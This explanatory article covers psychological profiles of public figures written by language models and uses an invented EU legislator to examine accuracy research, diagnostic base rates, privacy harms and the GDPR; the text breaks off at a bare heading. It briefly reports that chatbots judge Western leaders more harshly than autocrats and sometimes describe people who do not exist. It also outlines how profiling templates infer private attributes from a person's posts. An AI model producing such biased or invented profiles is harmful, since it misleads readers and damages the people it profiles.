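# Psychological profiles of public figures written by language models: privacy, consent and data protection

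## What is a model-generated psychological profile, and how is it made?

A psychological profile is a set of claims about a person's traits, motives, emotional state or mental health. Clinicians write profiles of patients they see in person, and biographers, columnists and intelligence services write them from a distance. The Star reported in *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) that analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency combine spies' reports with public information to predict how foreign leaders will behave, and that the agency has built a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of those leaders.

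Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, let anyone produce a rough psychological profile. A user types a name, asks what the person is really like, and gets several paragraphs of description within seconds. Often the name belongs to a public figure, meaning someone widely known because of their office, their work or an event. A prime minister and the winner of a television baking contest are both public figures, though to very different degrees.

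Anna Keller, an invented example, is a second-term member of a national parliament in the European Union and sits on the transport committee. She speaks in the chamber about once a month and posts online most days, and newspapers have published two or three feature articles about her. She has never published the results of a personality test, and nobody has asked her whether she wants a psychological profile written about her.

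### Four kinds of claim

A chatbot's answer about Keller will probably mix several kinds of statements in one paragraph without distinguishing them. They need to be separated because different evidence is relevant to each.

The trait claim "low in agreeableness" describes a relatively stable pattern in how Keller thinks, feels and behaves. The motive claim "driven by a need for approval" offers a reason for her behavior. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) lists goals and life narratives as parts of personality alongside traits, so a trait questionnaire does not measure them. Two observers could agree on Keller's entire voting record and still disagree about her motives.

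"Shows signs of a personality disorder" is a diagnostic claim. The hedge "shows signs of" does little to soften it, because "personality disorder" is a medical term and most readers will take the statement as a medical finding. "Privately not religious" is a claim about a sensitive attribute, something many people keep to themselves, such as belief, health or sexuality. Such facts are not strictly psychological, but a profile can easily include them, and a model can guess at them from indirect cues. For example, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested whether models could work out people's politics from their posts on Reddit and Debate.org. Keller's politics are already public because they are printed on the ballot paper, but her faith or lack of it is not listed there.

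A validated questionnaire could test the trait claim, and a clinician who examined Keller could test the diagnosis. Keller knows whether she is religious. It is hard to say what would settle the claim about her motive, and her own account of it might be wrong. The kinds of claim also overlap. "She craves applause" states a motive and suggests a trait, and some readers will take it to imply a disorder.

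### Traits, reputations and diagnoses

The vocabulary for trait claims comes mostly from the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Languages have thousands of words for personality, but ratings on those words are correlated. For example, people rated as organized also tend to be rated as hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists used these correlations to reduce the list to a handful of broad dimensions.

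As Schwaba and colleagues describe the five traits, openness includes curiosity, imagination and a feeling for art, while conscientiousness includes organization, productivity and responsibility. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion. Agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. Emotional stability is the calm end of a scale whose other end, neuroticism, includes anxiety and volatility. Each trait is a continuum on which everyone has a position, so "low in agreeableness" places Keller toward one end. The five traits are only a convenient description. Other languages and cultures yield somewhat different structures, and some traits, such as humor, fall outside the scheme.

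A second set of labels is the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which the psychologists Paulhus and Williams grouped together in 2002. *Short Dark Tetrad*, a study of a Polish questionnaire for these traits and sadism, associates narcissism with entitlement, grandiosity and a desire for admiration. Machiavellian people are strategic, cynical and manipulative. Psychopathy means impulsivity and little empathy, remorse or fear. Researchers usually measure these traits at a subclinical level, and a high score does not by itself imply a diagnosis. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* notes that Machiavellianism has never appeared in any edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, American psychiatry's standard handbook. Narcissistic personality disorder does appear there, and because the terms are similar, a chatbot can slip from saying that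 someone is "high in narcissism" to saying that they have the disorder.

A model-generated profile differs considerably from a clinical diagnosis. According to Zimmerman's *Overview of Personality Disorders*, a clinician can diagnose a personality disorder only if a patient's maladaptive traits form a persistent, inflexible pattern going back at least to adolescence or early adulthood. The pattern must affect at least two of four areas (thinking, emotional response, dealings with other people, and impulse control) and cause significant distress or impairment. The clinician must also rule out other causes, such as substance use or a head injury, and may need to ask family members or earlier clinicians for the patient's history. A language model working from twelve speeches a year on rail freight has none of this evidence.

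A claim about Keller's traits can also refer to either her perceived or her tested personality. Her perceived personality is how other people see her. Her tested personality is how she would score on a validated test, typically one in which she rates herself. Psychologists sometimes call the first reputation and the second identity, as *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* does. The two overlap only in part. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* reports that, for most traits, people's ratings of themselves correlate with other people's ratings of them at .30 to .55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The raters in such research are commonly friends, partners or colleagues, whereas most of Keller's voters know her from a screen. People also misjudge themselves, so self-ratings aren't necessarily accurate.

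### Starting from a name

A name-based profile needs no input except the name, because the model draws on associations it learned in training. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and adjusts it to predict the next word. If articles and posts about Keller often place her name near "combative" and "well prepared", the adjustments make the model more likely to produce those words near her name. The model stores numerical weights rather than a file on Keller, and these weights give her name a position relative to other words. In OpenAI's GPT-3, that position had 12,288 coordinates. *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) used those coordinates to estimate how the public sees famous people.

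When a user asks about Keller, the model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, from these associations and whatever is already in the conversation. The associations come largely from what other people wrote about her, so a name-based profile is closest to perceived personality. They can also become outdated, because if a scandal ruins Keller's reputation, the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again. The associations also depend on having enough text about a person, and there may not be enough about a transport committee member.

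A user can ask a model to describe a public figure in free prose or to fill in a questionnaire about them. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) used a questionnaire with ChatGPT-4. They asked how far "most people" would agree with each statement about a famous person, and reset the model after every question to keep one answer from influencing the next. The phrase "most people" makes this a question about reputation. Someone who types "What is Anna Keller really like?" leaves that phrase out, and the model then draws on much the same associations to write what reads as a description of Keller herself.

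The questionnaire in that study was the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which gives two statements to each of the Big Five and asks for a rating of each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Suppose the model rates Keller 6 on "extraverted, enthusiastic" and 3 on "reserved, quiet". The second statement points away from extraversion, so the scorer reverses it by subtracting the rating from 8, and then averages the two:

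8 − 3 = 5

(6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5

Keller's extraversion score of 5.5 out of 7 is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Human raters gave the 226 public figures in Cao and Kosinski's sample an average extraversion score of about 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Keller's score is a little over half a standard deviation above that average, which is outgoing for a famous person, but not remarkably so.

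The score is also coarse. If the model had answered 5 instead of 6 on the first statement, the result would have dropped to 5.0. The example on the test's scoring page (Gosling, *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*) starts from ratings of 5 and 2 and also arrives at 5.5, so the score alone is not enough to identify the answers behind it. Gosling and two co-authors designed the inventory for situations where time is short, and they acknowledge that it is somewhat inferior to longer tests. Reverse-scored statements pose a problem specific to language models, which handle them inconsistently. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness along with instability over time and a bias toward socially desirable answers.

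### Starting from a text

A text-based profile begins with material that the profiler gives the model, such as Keller's speeches, her posts or an interview. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as applied to Reddit users. The profiler collects a person's writings and inserts them into a fixed template of instructions. The model returns a profile that lists attributes with a value for each and, on request, the reasoning behind each guess. The profiler can then use the same template for the next person's writings.

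Unlike a keyword search, the model can draw inferences from small cues. When one commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 inferred that the commenter was in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. Staab and colleagues sought facts such as age, income and place of birth. With different instructions, the same template can be used to request Big Five scores or signs of anxiety.

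Several research groups have used language models to infer personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had people chat with a bot for 15 turns, then fed each transcript back to GPT-4 three times to score it. They compared the average scores with the results of a 60-item test that the same people took after the chat. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used transcripts of semi-structured interviews.

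In all of these the words came from research participants. Keller's case calls for more caution. She is not in the conversation, so a chatbot cannot ask her follow-up questions. An aide may have drafted the speech and a press officer may run the account, so a model that infers "high conscientiousness" from a budget speech may be describing the speechwriter. Even where the words are her own, she chose them to win a vote or hold a coalition together.

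The two methods are also hard to keep separate. If the pasted speech includes Keller's name, the model can draw on everything it associates with that name as well as on the text, and the answer doesn't show how much each contributed. Deleting the name helps, but the model may still recognize a well-known speech.

A chatbot with web search switched on typically turns the question into one or more queries, retrieves pages and adds passages from them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from both those passages and its trained associations. So a user who supplied only a name gets a profile based partly on texts the user did not choose. Search can make up for outdated training data, but it can also bring in a hostile column from last week or a page about a different Anna Keller. Much of what it finds will be written about Keller rather than by her, so the profile is again drawing on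 her reputation. Links in the answer help a reader check particular statements, but a sentence such as "colleagues find her cold" may rest on a linked article, on training, or on both.

### What is new about it

People have always speculated about politicians' characters, and a columnist who calls a minister a narcissist seldom asks permission first. One change is that language models make such profiling much cheaper and faster. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labeling 520 Reddit profiles by hand. They estimated that the 2023 models they tested were 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labelers, which would cut the same job to about half an hour. A biographer spends years on one subject, and no publisher would have commissioned a book profiling every member of a parliament. Scoring 600 members on ten items each takes 6,000 short questions, which a simple script can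 send to a model overnight.

Chatbots also differ from columnists in tone. Readers know that a columnist has opinions and can allow for them. A chatbot's even, faintly clinical prose, sometimes with figures given to a decimal place, gives readers no such cue. Its judgments are less even than its tone, since chatbots are more likely to criticize Western leaders than authoritarian ones, according to research that Euronews reported in *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026).

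It is also unclear who is responsible for a model-generated profile. A biographer signs the book and can lose a libel suit over it, and a newspaper has an editor who prints corrections. When a chatbot generates the claim that Keller needs approval, it may be one that no person has ever made. The company that trained the model did not write the sentence, the user only asked a question, and the journalists whose articles were used in training wrote something else. Keller may never learn of the claim, since it may appear only in a stranger's chat.

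The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The data subject is the person the data are about, here Keller. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and is legally responsible for that processing. Candidates here include the company behind the chatbot and the user who typed the question. Consent means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to the processing. Keller has not consented, though the GDPR also allows processing on other grounds.

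## How accurate are these profiles, and accurate about what?

A profile of Anna Keller can match her reputation, her results on a personality test, or neither. Researchers have found that models predict the reputations of very famous people well. But most researchers who compare models' predictions with people's own test scores find that the models do only somewhat better than chance.

Most of this research reports accuracy as a correlation, written r. A correlation reflects whether a model ranks people in roughly the right order, so it can be high even if the model rates everybody a point too low.

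### Predicting a reputation from a name

In the founding study, Cao and Kosinski used GPT-3's coordinates for people's names, known as embeddings, to predict how others perceive those people's personalities. They started with the 300 public figures whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, leaving out anyone born before 1900 and limiting the number of artists to 100. Each of 600 online raters scored ten randomly chosen figures on likability and on the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, and could skip anyone unfamiliar. The researchers dropped the 74 figures who were each recognized by fewer than ten raters, which left 226. They used each remaining figure's average ratings as the perceived personality to predict.

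The researchers predicted the human ratings with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the coordinates to the ratings. Because there were far more coordinates than people, an ordinary regression could fit the ratings perfectly and still be useless for anyone new. Ridge regression penalizes large weights to reduce this risk. The researchers also divided the public figures into 20 groups and predicted each group's ratings with a formula fitted to the other 19, so a figure's own ratings never went into that figure's prediction.

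The predictions correlated with the average human ratings at .70 to .80. The headline figures of .78 to .88 are higher because they include a correction for noise in the ratings. Different raters don't agree perfectly, and the reliability of the averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, ran from .79 to .88. The correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a raw correlation of .70 and a reliability of .80, this gives:

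.70 / √.80 ≈ .78

The corrected figure estimates how well the predictions would match a reputation measured without error.

Much of a person's reputation reflects whether people like them. In the human ratings, likability correlated with agreeableness at .89, emotional stability at .75 and conscientiousness at .62, but with extraversion at only .16. A model could therefore get much of a profile right just from how warmly or harshly people write about a name. After controlling for likability, gender and birth year, the corrected correlations fell to between .53 for emotional stability and .70 for extraversion (raw values .43 to .61), so GPT-3's coordinates carried information about specific traits as well as general approval. But if commentators dislike Keller, a profile based on her name may also describe her as anxious and disorganized without evidence of either.

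In their later study, Cao and Kosinski dropped the regression and had ChatGPT-4 fill in the inventory itself, using the existing human ratings only to check its answers. Its scores correlated with those ratings at between .76 for openness and .87 for agreeableness, compared with .25 to .77 for the older ChatGPT-3.5. Over ten complete runs, ChatGPT-4's scores agreed with one another at .95 to .98. Individual human raters correlated with the human average at .56 to .66, so the model predicted average opinion better than a single member of the public did. This is probably because one rater has personal likes and dislikes, whereas the training text combines the opinions of many writers, whose quirks partly cancel out.

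Because the prompt referred to "most people", the model was predicting reputation, and its predictions were compared with a survey of what people thought. Neither study included personality tests taken by the figures themselves. A correlation of .87 for agreeableness means that ChatGPT-4 could predict whom the raters would call agreeable, though some of those people may be quite different in private.

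It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond extremely famous people. In both studies, predicted profiles matched human ones slightly better for people with more Wikipedia page views (r of about .15), but everyone in the sample was famous, and Keller is far less famous than any of them. About a quarter of the original 300 figures were excluded because too few raters knew them. Those figures were among the most-viewed people on Wikipedia, so a member of a transport committee may have no settled public reputation for a model to predict.

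No team appears to have repeated the questionnaire study with a newer model, and the closest recent evidence is indirect. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), several models rated how socially attractive people seemed from written profiles. Some models gave higher ratings overall, but they ranked the profiles in much the same order, and human raters ranked them similarly. The researchers constructed the profiles themselves, so the result concerns first impressions from a description, not what models associate with a real name.

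*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used real names. When asked to match adjectives to the candidates, the models abstained more often on "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than on "tenacious", "popular" and "divisive". GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models abstained the most and Perplexity by far the least. Safety training may explain this, though the researchers could not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the adjectives a voter sees attached to Keller could depend on which chatbot the voter uses.

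### Predicting a person's own test scores

Researchers have mostly studied private individuals because it is easier to get test scores from ordinary volunteers than from politicians. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item Big Five test. The models rated the updates in batches of 20, three times over, and the researchers averaged the results. Across the five traits, the average correlation with the test scores was .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. Most correlations came close to their maximum well before the 200th update, so adding more of Keller's posts might not help much.

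For 68 of these users, Facebook friends had also filled in a short questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own scores at about .30 on average, so the models were roughly as accurate as the friends. The sample is small, and the result reflects the limits of the friends' judgment as much as the models' ability.

Peters and Matz also found a possible gender bias. Women in the sample rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, and both models produced a much larger gap. The models ranked people about equally well within each gender. A text-based profile of Keller could therefore describe her as more agreeable than a male colleague partly because she is a woman.

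The correlations were no higher with newer models and a different set of users. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians, most of them under 26. The researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the answers over runs, years and models. Even after this averaging and a correction for noise in the questionnaire, the correlations with self-reports ranged only from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness. The absolute errors were also large for some traits. On the seven-point scale for conscientiousness, the combined scores differed from people's self-ratings by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.05 for random numbers.

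LinkedIn profiles are closer to Keller's situation because people write them for an audience. Tobias Härtel gave 406 of them to Microsoft Copilot, twice each, and compared its ratings with test scores. The highest correlation was .24, for intelligence. Openness and extraversion reached .20, and ratings of less visible traits agreed less with the test scores. Copilot's ratings were also too positive and too close together, and they did not distinguish one trait from another. Härtel concluded that claims of valid personality inference from LinkedIn are overoptimistic and could harm job applicants.

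Wright and colleagues reported a much more favorable result in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. Scores from their seven models agreed with self-reports at least as well as several established benchmarks did, including ratings by other people. The average across models did best. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a questionnaire alone. The University of Michigan suggested in a press release about the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, that generative AI may understand people better than close family and friends do.

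That wording makes the benchmark sound more demanding than it is. Self-ratings and other people's ratings agree only in part, so a model can match a friend's accuracy and still be wrong about a great deal. The participants also supplied their passing thoughts and accounts of their days, which are unusually revealing. Keller's speeches on rail freight contain little material of that kind.

Personal material does not guarantee good results either. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 518 adults talked about their lives and how they coped with stress, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. When the researchers simply prompted GPT-5 mini to rate the speakers, the correlations between its scores and self-reports ranged from −.09 to .16. It is not clear why this result is so much worse than the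 one in *Nature Human Behaviour*, but the two teams used different models, material and ways of combining scores.

Zhu and colleagues got far better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, which means training it further on examples that include the correct answers. They used 80% of the interviews for training and tested the model on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, although the result for extraversion was unstable between runs. The sample pooled firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, trauma survivors, students and other adults, and each group was asked different interview questions, so the model might have gained some of its accuracy by recognizing each speaker's group. Fine-tuning also requires data from many people with known test scores, which a user who types Keller's name into a chatbot doesn't have.

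*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same ordering. Every method had some validity, but plain prompting gave the weakest results and fine-tuning the strongest. Models trained to predict direct evaluations of what people had written reached an average correlation of .83, so the models were best at reproducing an impression, as they were with famous names.

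### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Asking a chatbot for Keller's profile a second time is a poor test of whether the profile is accurate, because a model can give consistent ratings that have little to do with how people see themselves. In the Italian Facebook study, Marengo and colleagues repeated their prompts, and Gemini's agreeableness ratings for the latest year of posts agreed with one another at .98. Those ratings correlated with people's self-reported agreeableness at .14, or .24 after correction.

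In classical test theory, two reliabilities set a ceiling on the correlation between a rating and a test:

maximum r = √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

Low reliability limits how well a model's ratings can correlate with a test. Härtel found that Copilot's two ratings of the same profile correlated as low as .31 for some traits, so those ratings could not correlate above √.31, or about .56, with even a perfect test. High reliability raises this limit but does not guarantee accuracy. At a reliability of .98 the limit is .99, and Gemini's actual correlation was far below it.

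Asking a different chatbot is a better check, but still a weak one. Marengo and colleagues averaged each model's scores over both years and found that GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other at .58 to .83, depending on the trait, which is much closer than either model came to the self-reports. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that both models detect similar, personality-relevant signals. It could equally come from shared stereotypes, since developers train competing models on much of the same kind of text, so two chatbots that both describe Keller as cold may have made the same mistake.

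Self-reports are an imperfect standard too. In the Italian sample, answers to the two agreeableness statements on the ten-item questionnaire were only loosely related to each other. Outsiders can also sometimes notice things that people miss about themselves. Marengo's team found that scores from one year of posts correlated with scores from the next at .44 to .60, so the scores reflected something lasting, though it is harder to say whether that was personality or a habitual style of posting.

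### Human experts disagree as well

Political commentators routinely judge the character of people they have never met. Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, tested how closely their judgments agree. They asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who specialize in American politics to rate Donald Trump, then in his first term as president, on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Seven did. One who declined did not feel competent to rate someone's personality without being a psychologist.

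The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. By convention, .80 is satisfactory and .667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Only agreeableness exceeded .667, at .71. Alpha was .53 for extraversion, .47 for both openness and neuroticism, and .31 for conscientiousness. On some narrower qualities, such as goal-striving, the experts' agreement was indistinguishable from chance. These experts had an exceptional amount of unscripted footage, and as Belgians they had no vote in American elections. Judges of Keller would have much less evidence and probably a stronger partisan interest.

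In this study, seven people rated one unusual politician. Joly and Hofmans reject the conclusion that humans cannot agree on reputations, and note that an average over many raters is more reliable than any single rater. Their result fits the finding that individual raters only moderately match the public average. A model that predicts this average may well be a more reliable guide to a politician's reputation than a single pundit. But the experts' disagreement doesn't make the model any more accurate about the politician's inner life, because nobody has measured that in either case.

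Models also rate people differently from human judges. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) describes research in which ten people and six chatbots rated written self-descriptions, including those of 70 human volunteers. Both groups could draw conclusions about traits, but the chatbots gave the human writers higher scores for openness and self-esteem than the human raters did.

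### Reading a politician's own words

What a politician says in public depends partly on personality and partly on strategy, and nobody can determine the share of each in a given sentence, as Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) explain in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*. Speeches and posts therefore don't reveal the inner person either, although they seem less dependent on reputation because the words come from the politician or at least the politician's office. Questionnaires have a similar problem, because politicians have reason to present themselves favorably there too. Birkenmaier and Lechner therefore set out to measure "public personality", the traits that politicians display.

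One study used interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches by 46 leading German politicians from 2017 to 2024. It looked for agency (the drive to lead and take control) and communion (empathy and compassion for others), two broader qualities than the Big Five traits, which it did not use. Three human coders labeled 1,000 sentences, and their agreement (alpha) was .70 to .78 for the two qualities. About 94% of the sentences contained no strong cue to either quality, and 89% contained no cue at all, strong or weak.

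Several computer models then sorted sentences into agency, communion or neither. The best, DeepSeek-V3, reached an F1 score of .77. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o reached .76, while the much smaller Llama 3-8B stayed around .60 or below. These scores measure how well the models agreed with human coders about individual sentences, not how well they understood the speaker.

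Birkenmaier and Lechner also checked the model's labels by comparing parties. They expected politicians on the left to show more communion, and the labels matched this expectation. Communion cues appeared in 19% of sentences from the Left party, 12% from the Greens, 8% from the conservative CDU and about 6% from the right-wing AfD. But a politician who argues for higher disability benefits will tend to talk about the needs of disadvantaged people whatever her temperament. The researchers tried to separate personality from ideology in their coding rules, but they acknowledge that the two are not always easy to tell apart.

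Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalyzed the party comparison to see how much it depended on the researchers' choices. They reran it under 960 combinations of models, prompts, training data, sentence samples and statistical methods. Most estimates still linked parties further to the right with less communion. The size of the link varied with the model, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the others. In one of the two statistical analyses, most results from a sample of 300 sentences per party were statistically indistinguishable from no link, though this sample was also much smaller than the original.

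Some models often failed to classify a sentence at all. One of them, Teuken, failed on more than half of the sentences in every configuration, and the failures were spread unevenly across the parties. Uneven failures can distort a comparison between parties even when the remaining labels are correct. Linde and colleagues did not rerun DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o because they consider results from externally hosted models impossible to reproduce. So their reanalysis supports the general direction of the finding but gives little reason to trust an exact figure from any one model.

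These results are averages over thousands of sentences. A chatbot that profiles Keller from a few speeches has far less text, and if her sentences resemble those of the German politicians, roughly nine in ten contain no cue to agency or communion. A careful human reader might decline to judge. ChatGPT-4 is not good at noticing when a text is too thin or unsuitable, according to research summarized by Università Cattolica, and models sometimes even describe a person who does not exist.

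### What a correlation means for one person

Readers can't easily tell from a correlation how often a profile will be right about an individual. One way to translate the correlation is to calculate how often a model would put someone in the correct half of the population, for example the more or the less agreeable half. This calculation assumes that the model's scores and the true scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional form of the bell curve.

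Let X be the model's score and Y the true score, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If their correlation is r, then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is random noise unrelated to X. On a graph with X on one axis and Z on the other, people scatter evenly in every direction around the center. Those for whom X and Y are both above average fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Those for whom both are below average fill an identical wedge on the opposite side. Adding the two wedges and dividing by 2π gives:

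chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A model with no information would be right 50% of the time. A model would be right about 58% of the time at r = .24, the best figure for LinkedIn profiles, and about 84% of the time at r = .87, the best figure for predicting reputations. The table gives approximate percentages for several of the published results, calculated with the same formula.

| Study | Material and model | Compared with | r | Correct half |
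|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Kosinski | Famous names, ChatGPT-4 | Public's ratings | .76 to .87 | 77% to 84% |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts, GPT-4 | Own test scores | .26 to .33 | 58% to 61% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts, two models combined | Own test scores, corrected for noise | .18 to .31 | 56% to 60% |
| Härtel | LinkedIn profiles, Copilot | Own test scores, three best results | .20 to .24 | 56% to 58% |
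| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, prompted GPT-5 mini | Own test scores | −.09 to .16 | 47% to 55% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | Own test scores, best trait | .72 | 76% |

These percentages are averages over everyone, including the many people near the middle, who are easy to misplace. A model does better when it gives someone an extreme score. Suppose it rates Keller two standard deviations below average on agreeableness, lower than about 98% of people. If r is .24, the chance that she belongs in the less agreeable half is about 69%. The best estimate of her true score is the model's score multiplied by r, which is only about half a standard deviation below average. A profile that calls her "strikingly disagreeable" would considerably overstate the evidence, though it probably has the direction right.

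For claims about motives there is no such calculation, because none of these studies had a standard against which to test them.

### Why most diagnostic labels would be wrong

Diagnostic claims face a further difficulty because any particular disorder is uncommon. Suppose that 2% of politicians have a certain personality disorder, and that a model correctly labels 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). These numbers are hypothetical, and the two accuracy rates are generous given language models' weak results on ordinary traits.

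Among 1,000 politicians, 20 have the disorder and the model labels 16 of them. Of the 980 who don't have it, the model wrongly labels 10%, which is 98 people. The share of labels that are correct is:

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

About six out of seven labeled politicians would not have the disorder, even though the model classifies 90% of all politicians correctly. This result depends heavily on how often the model wrongly labels healthy politicians. If it did so only 1% of the time, about 62% of its labels would be correct. Running the model again would not necessarily remove the false labels, because a consistent model would wrongly label mostly the same 98 people each time. No one can simply look up the real error rates for a chatbot's diagnoses of politicians. Measuring them would require clinicians to examine many politicians, including those the chatbot had cleared.

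## What harm can a profile do to the person it describes?

A profile of Anna Keller could hurt her whether it is right or wrong. Often it will do no harm, because most people who ask a chatbot about a member of a transport committee will read the answer once and forget it. Researchers seem to have studied the steps that could lead to harm more than the harm itself. Studying the harm would require following real politicians before and after chatbots began to describe them. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and some harms are supported only by argument.

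### False claims and reputation

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that Keller is cold and only wants applause. The claim harms Keller only if the voter believes it, at least a little, and acts on that belief.

There is a fair amount of evidence that beliefs about a public figure's personality matter. In their study of famous names, Cao and Kosinski cite research linking politicians' perceived personality to election results, approval ratings and geopolitics. They also cite work linking chief executives' perceived personality to their own success and to their companies' reputation, valuation and performance. Celebrities' perceived personality affects what consumers think of the brands they promote, and musicians' affects their music's popularity. Cao and Kosinski add that perceptions have consequences whether or not they are accurate, as people who have suffered from stereotypes know.

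Some of these links may partly reflect reverse causation. A voter who already supports Keller's party may find her warm for that reason, and would have voted for her anyway. Still, a reputation for coldness probably does a politician some harm.

It is less clear that a chatbot's profile changes what a reader believes. A voter who has watched Keller for years will probably discount a description that doesn't fit, but someone who has never heard of her has nothing to compare it with. She is also more likely to lose a place on a candidate list or a charity's board than an election. A party official or a charity choosing a trustee might look her up, and either could drop her after one bad paragraph without telling her why.

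### Correct inferences about private matters

A true claim can also harm Keller if she had chosen to keep the matter private. Cao and Kosinski warn that a model's associations with a name may contain information about traits the person would rather not disclose. They think a model might extract intimate information even when the training text has no explicit cues, though their study did not test this.

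Suppose a chatbot guesses that Keller is privately not religious. If the guess is right, she can no longer decide whether or when to tell her constituents. A wrong guess can also harm her, because the obvious way to rebut it is to say what she does believe, which she had also kept private, and silence may look like confirmation.

The best evidence on what people mind about inferences comes from ordinary chatbot users. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and draws conclusions the person never stated. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated 215 of these conclusions about themselves. Each participant chose about half of the conclusions they rated, and the tool added others that it scored as especially sensitive.

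Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 on a five-point scale, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants found 22 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. Another 15 were accurate but still unwelcome, including one that touched on gender identity and one that revealed unpublished research. Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average rating of 1.74) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17).

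Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the chatbot company, which would use the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and got something in return.

Unlike the participants, Keller gets no help with her email in exchange for being profiled, and the profile goes to any stranger who types her name. By that reasoning, she should mind more than they did. But she went into politics expecting scrutiny, and the study's sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The study explains reasonably well why inferences bother people, but it can't show how much they bother politicians.

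### Mental-health labels

A diagnostic claim can be false or intrusive, and it can also change how people interpret a person's other behavior. Once colleagues have read that Keller "shows signs of a personality disorder", they may take her anger about a delayed rail bill as a symptom and her calm the following week as an effort to hide it. She could answer with a medical assessment, but that would mean publishing her health records to refute a guess that is probably wrong.

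Language models also learn to associate trait descriptions closely with health labels. Cao and Kosinski applied the formulas they had fitted to ratings of public figures to 525 adjectives. "Alcoholic" ranked as the third most characteristic word for both low conscientiousness and low emotional stability, although the questionnaire behind the ratings never mentioned alcohol. "Depressed" ranked third for low extraversion.

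Cao and Kosinski regard the alcohol result as a success because earlier research had linked alcohol addiction to the same traits. But a correlation across many people can be badly misleading about one person. The name of a politician known for missing deadlines would sit near a word for addiction even if she never drank. The result concerns the positions of words in GPT-3, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot writing a profile would infer addiction from such a reputation.

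A profile may also harm people who really have the condition it names. When commentators attribute a politician's lies to a disorder, they also suggest that people with the disorder lie. Others with the same diagnosis may then be more reluctant to tell an employer about it or to seek treatment. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on experiments with model-generated profiles.

### Manipulation and impersonation

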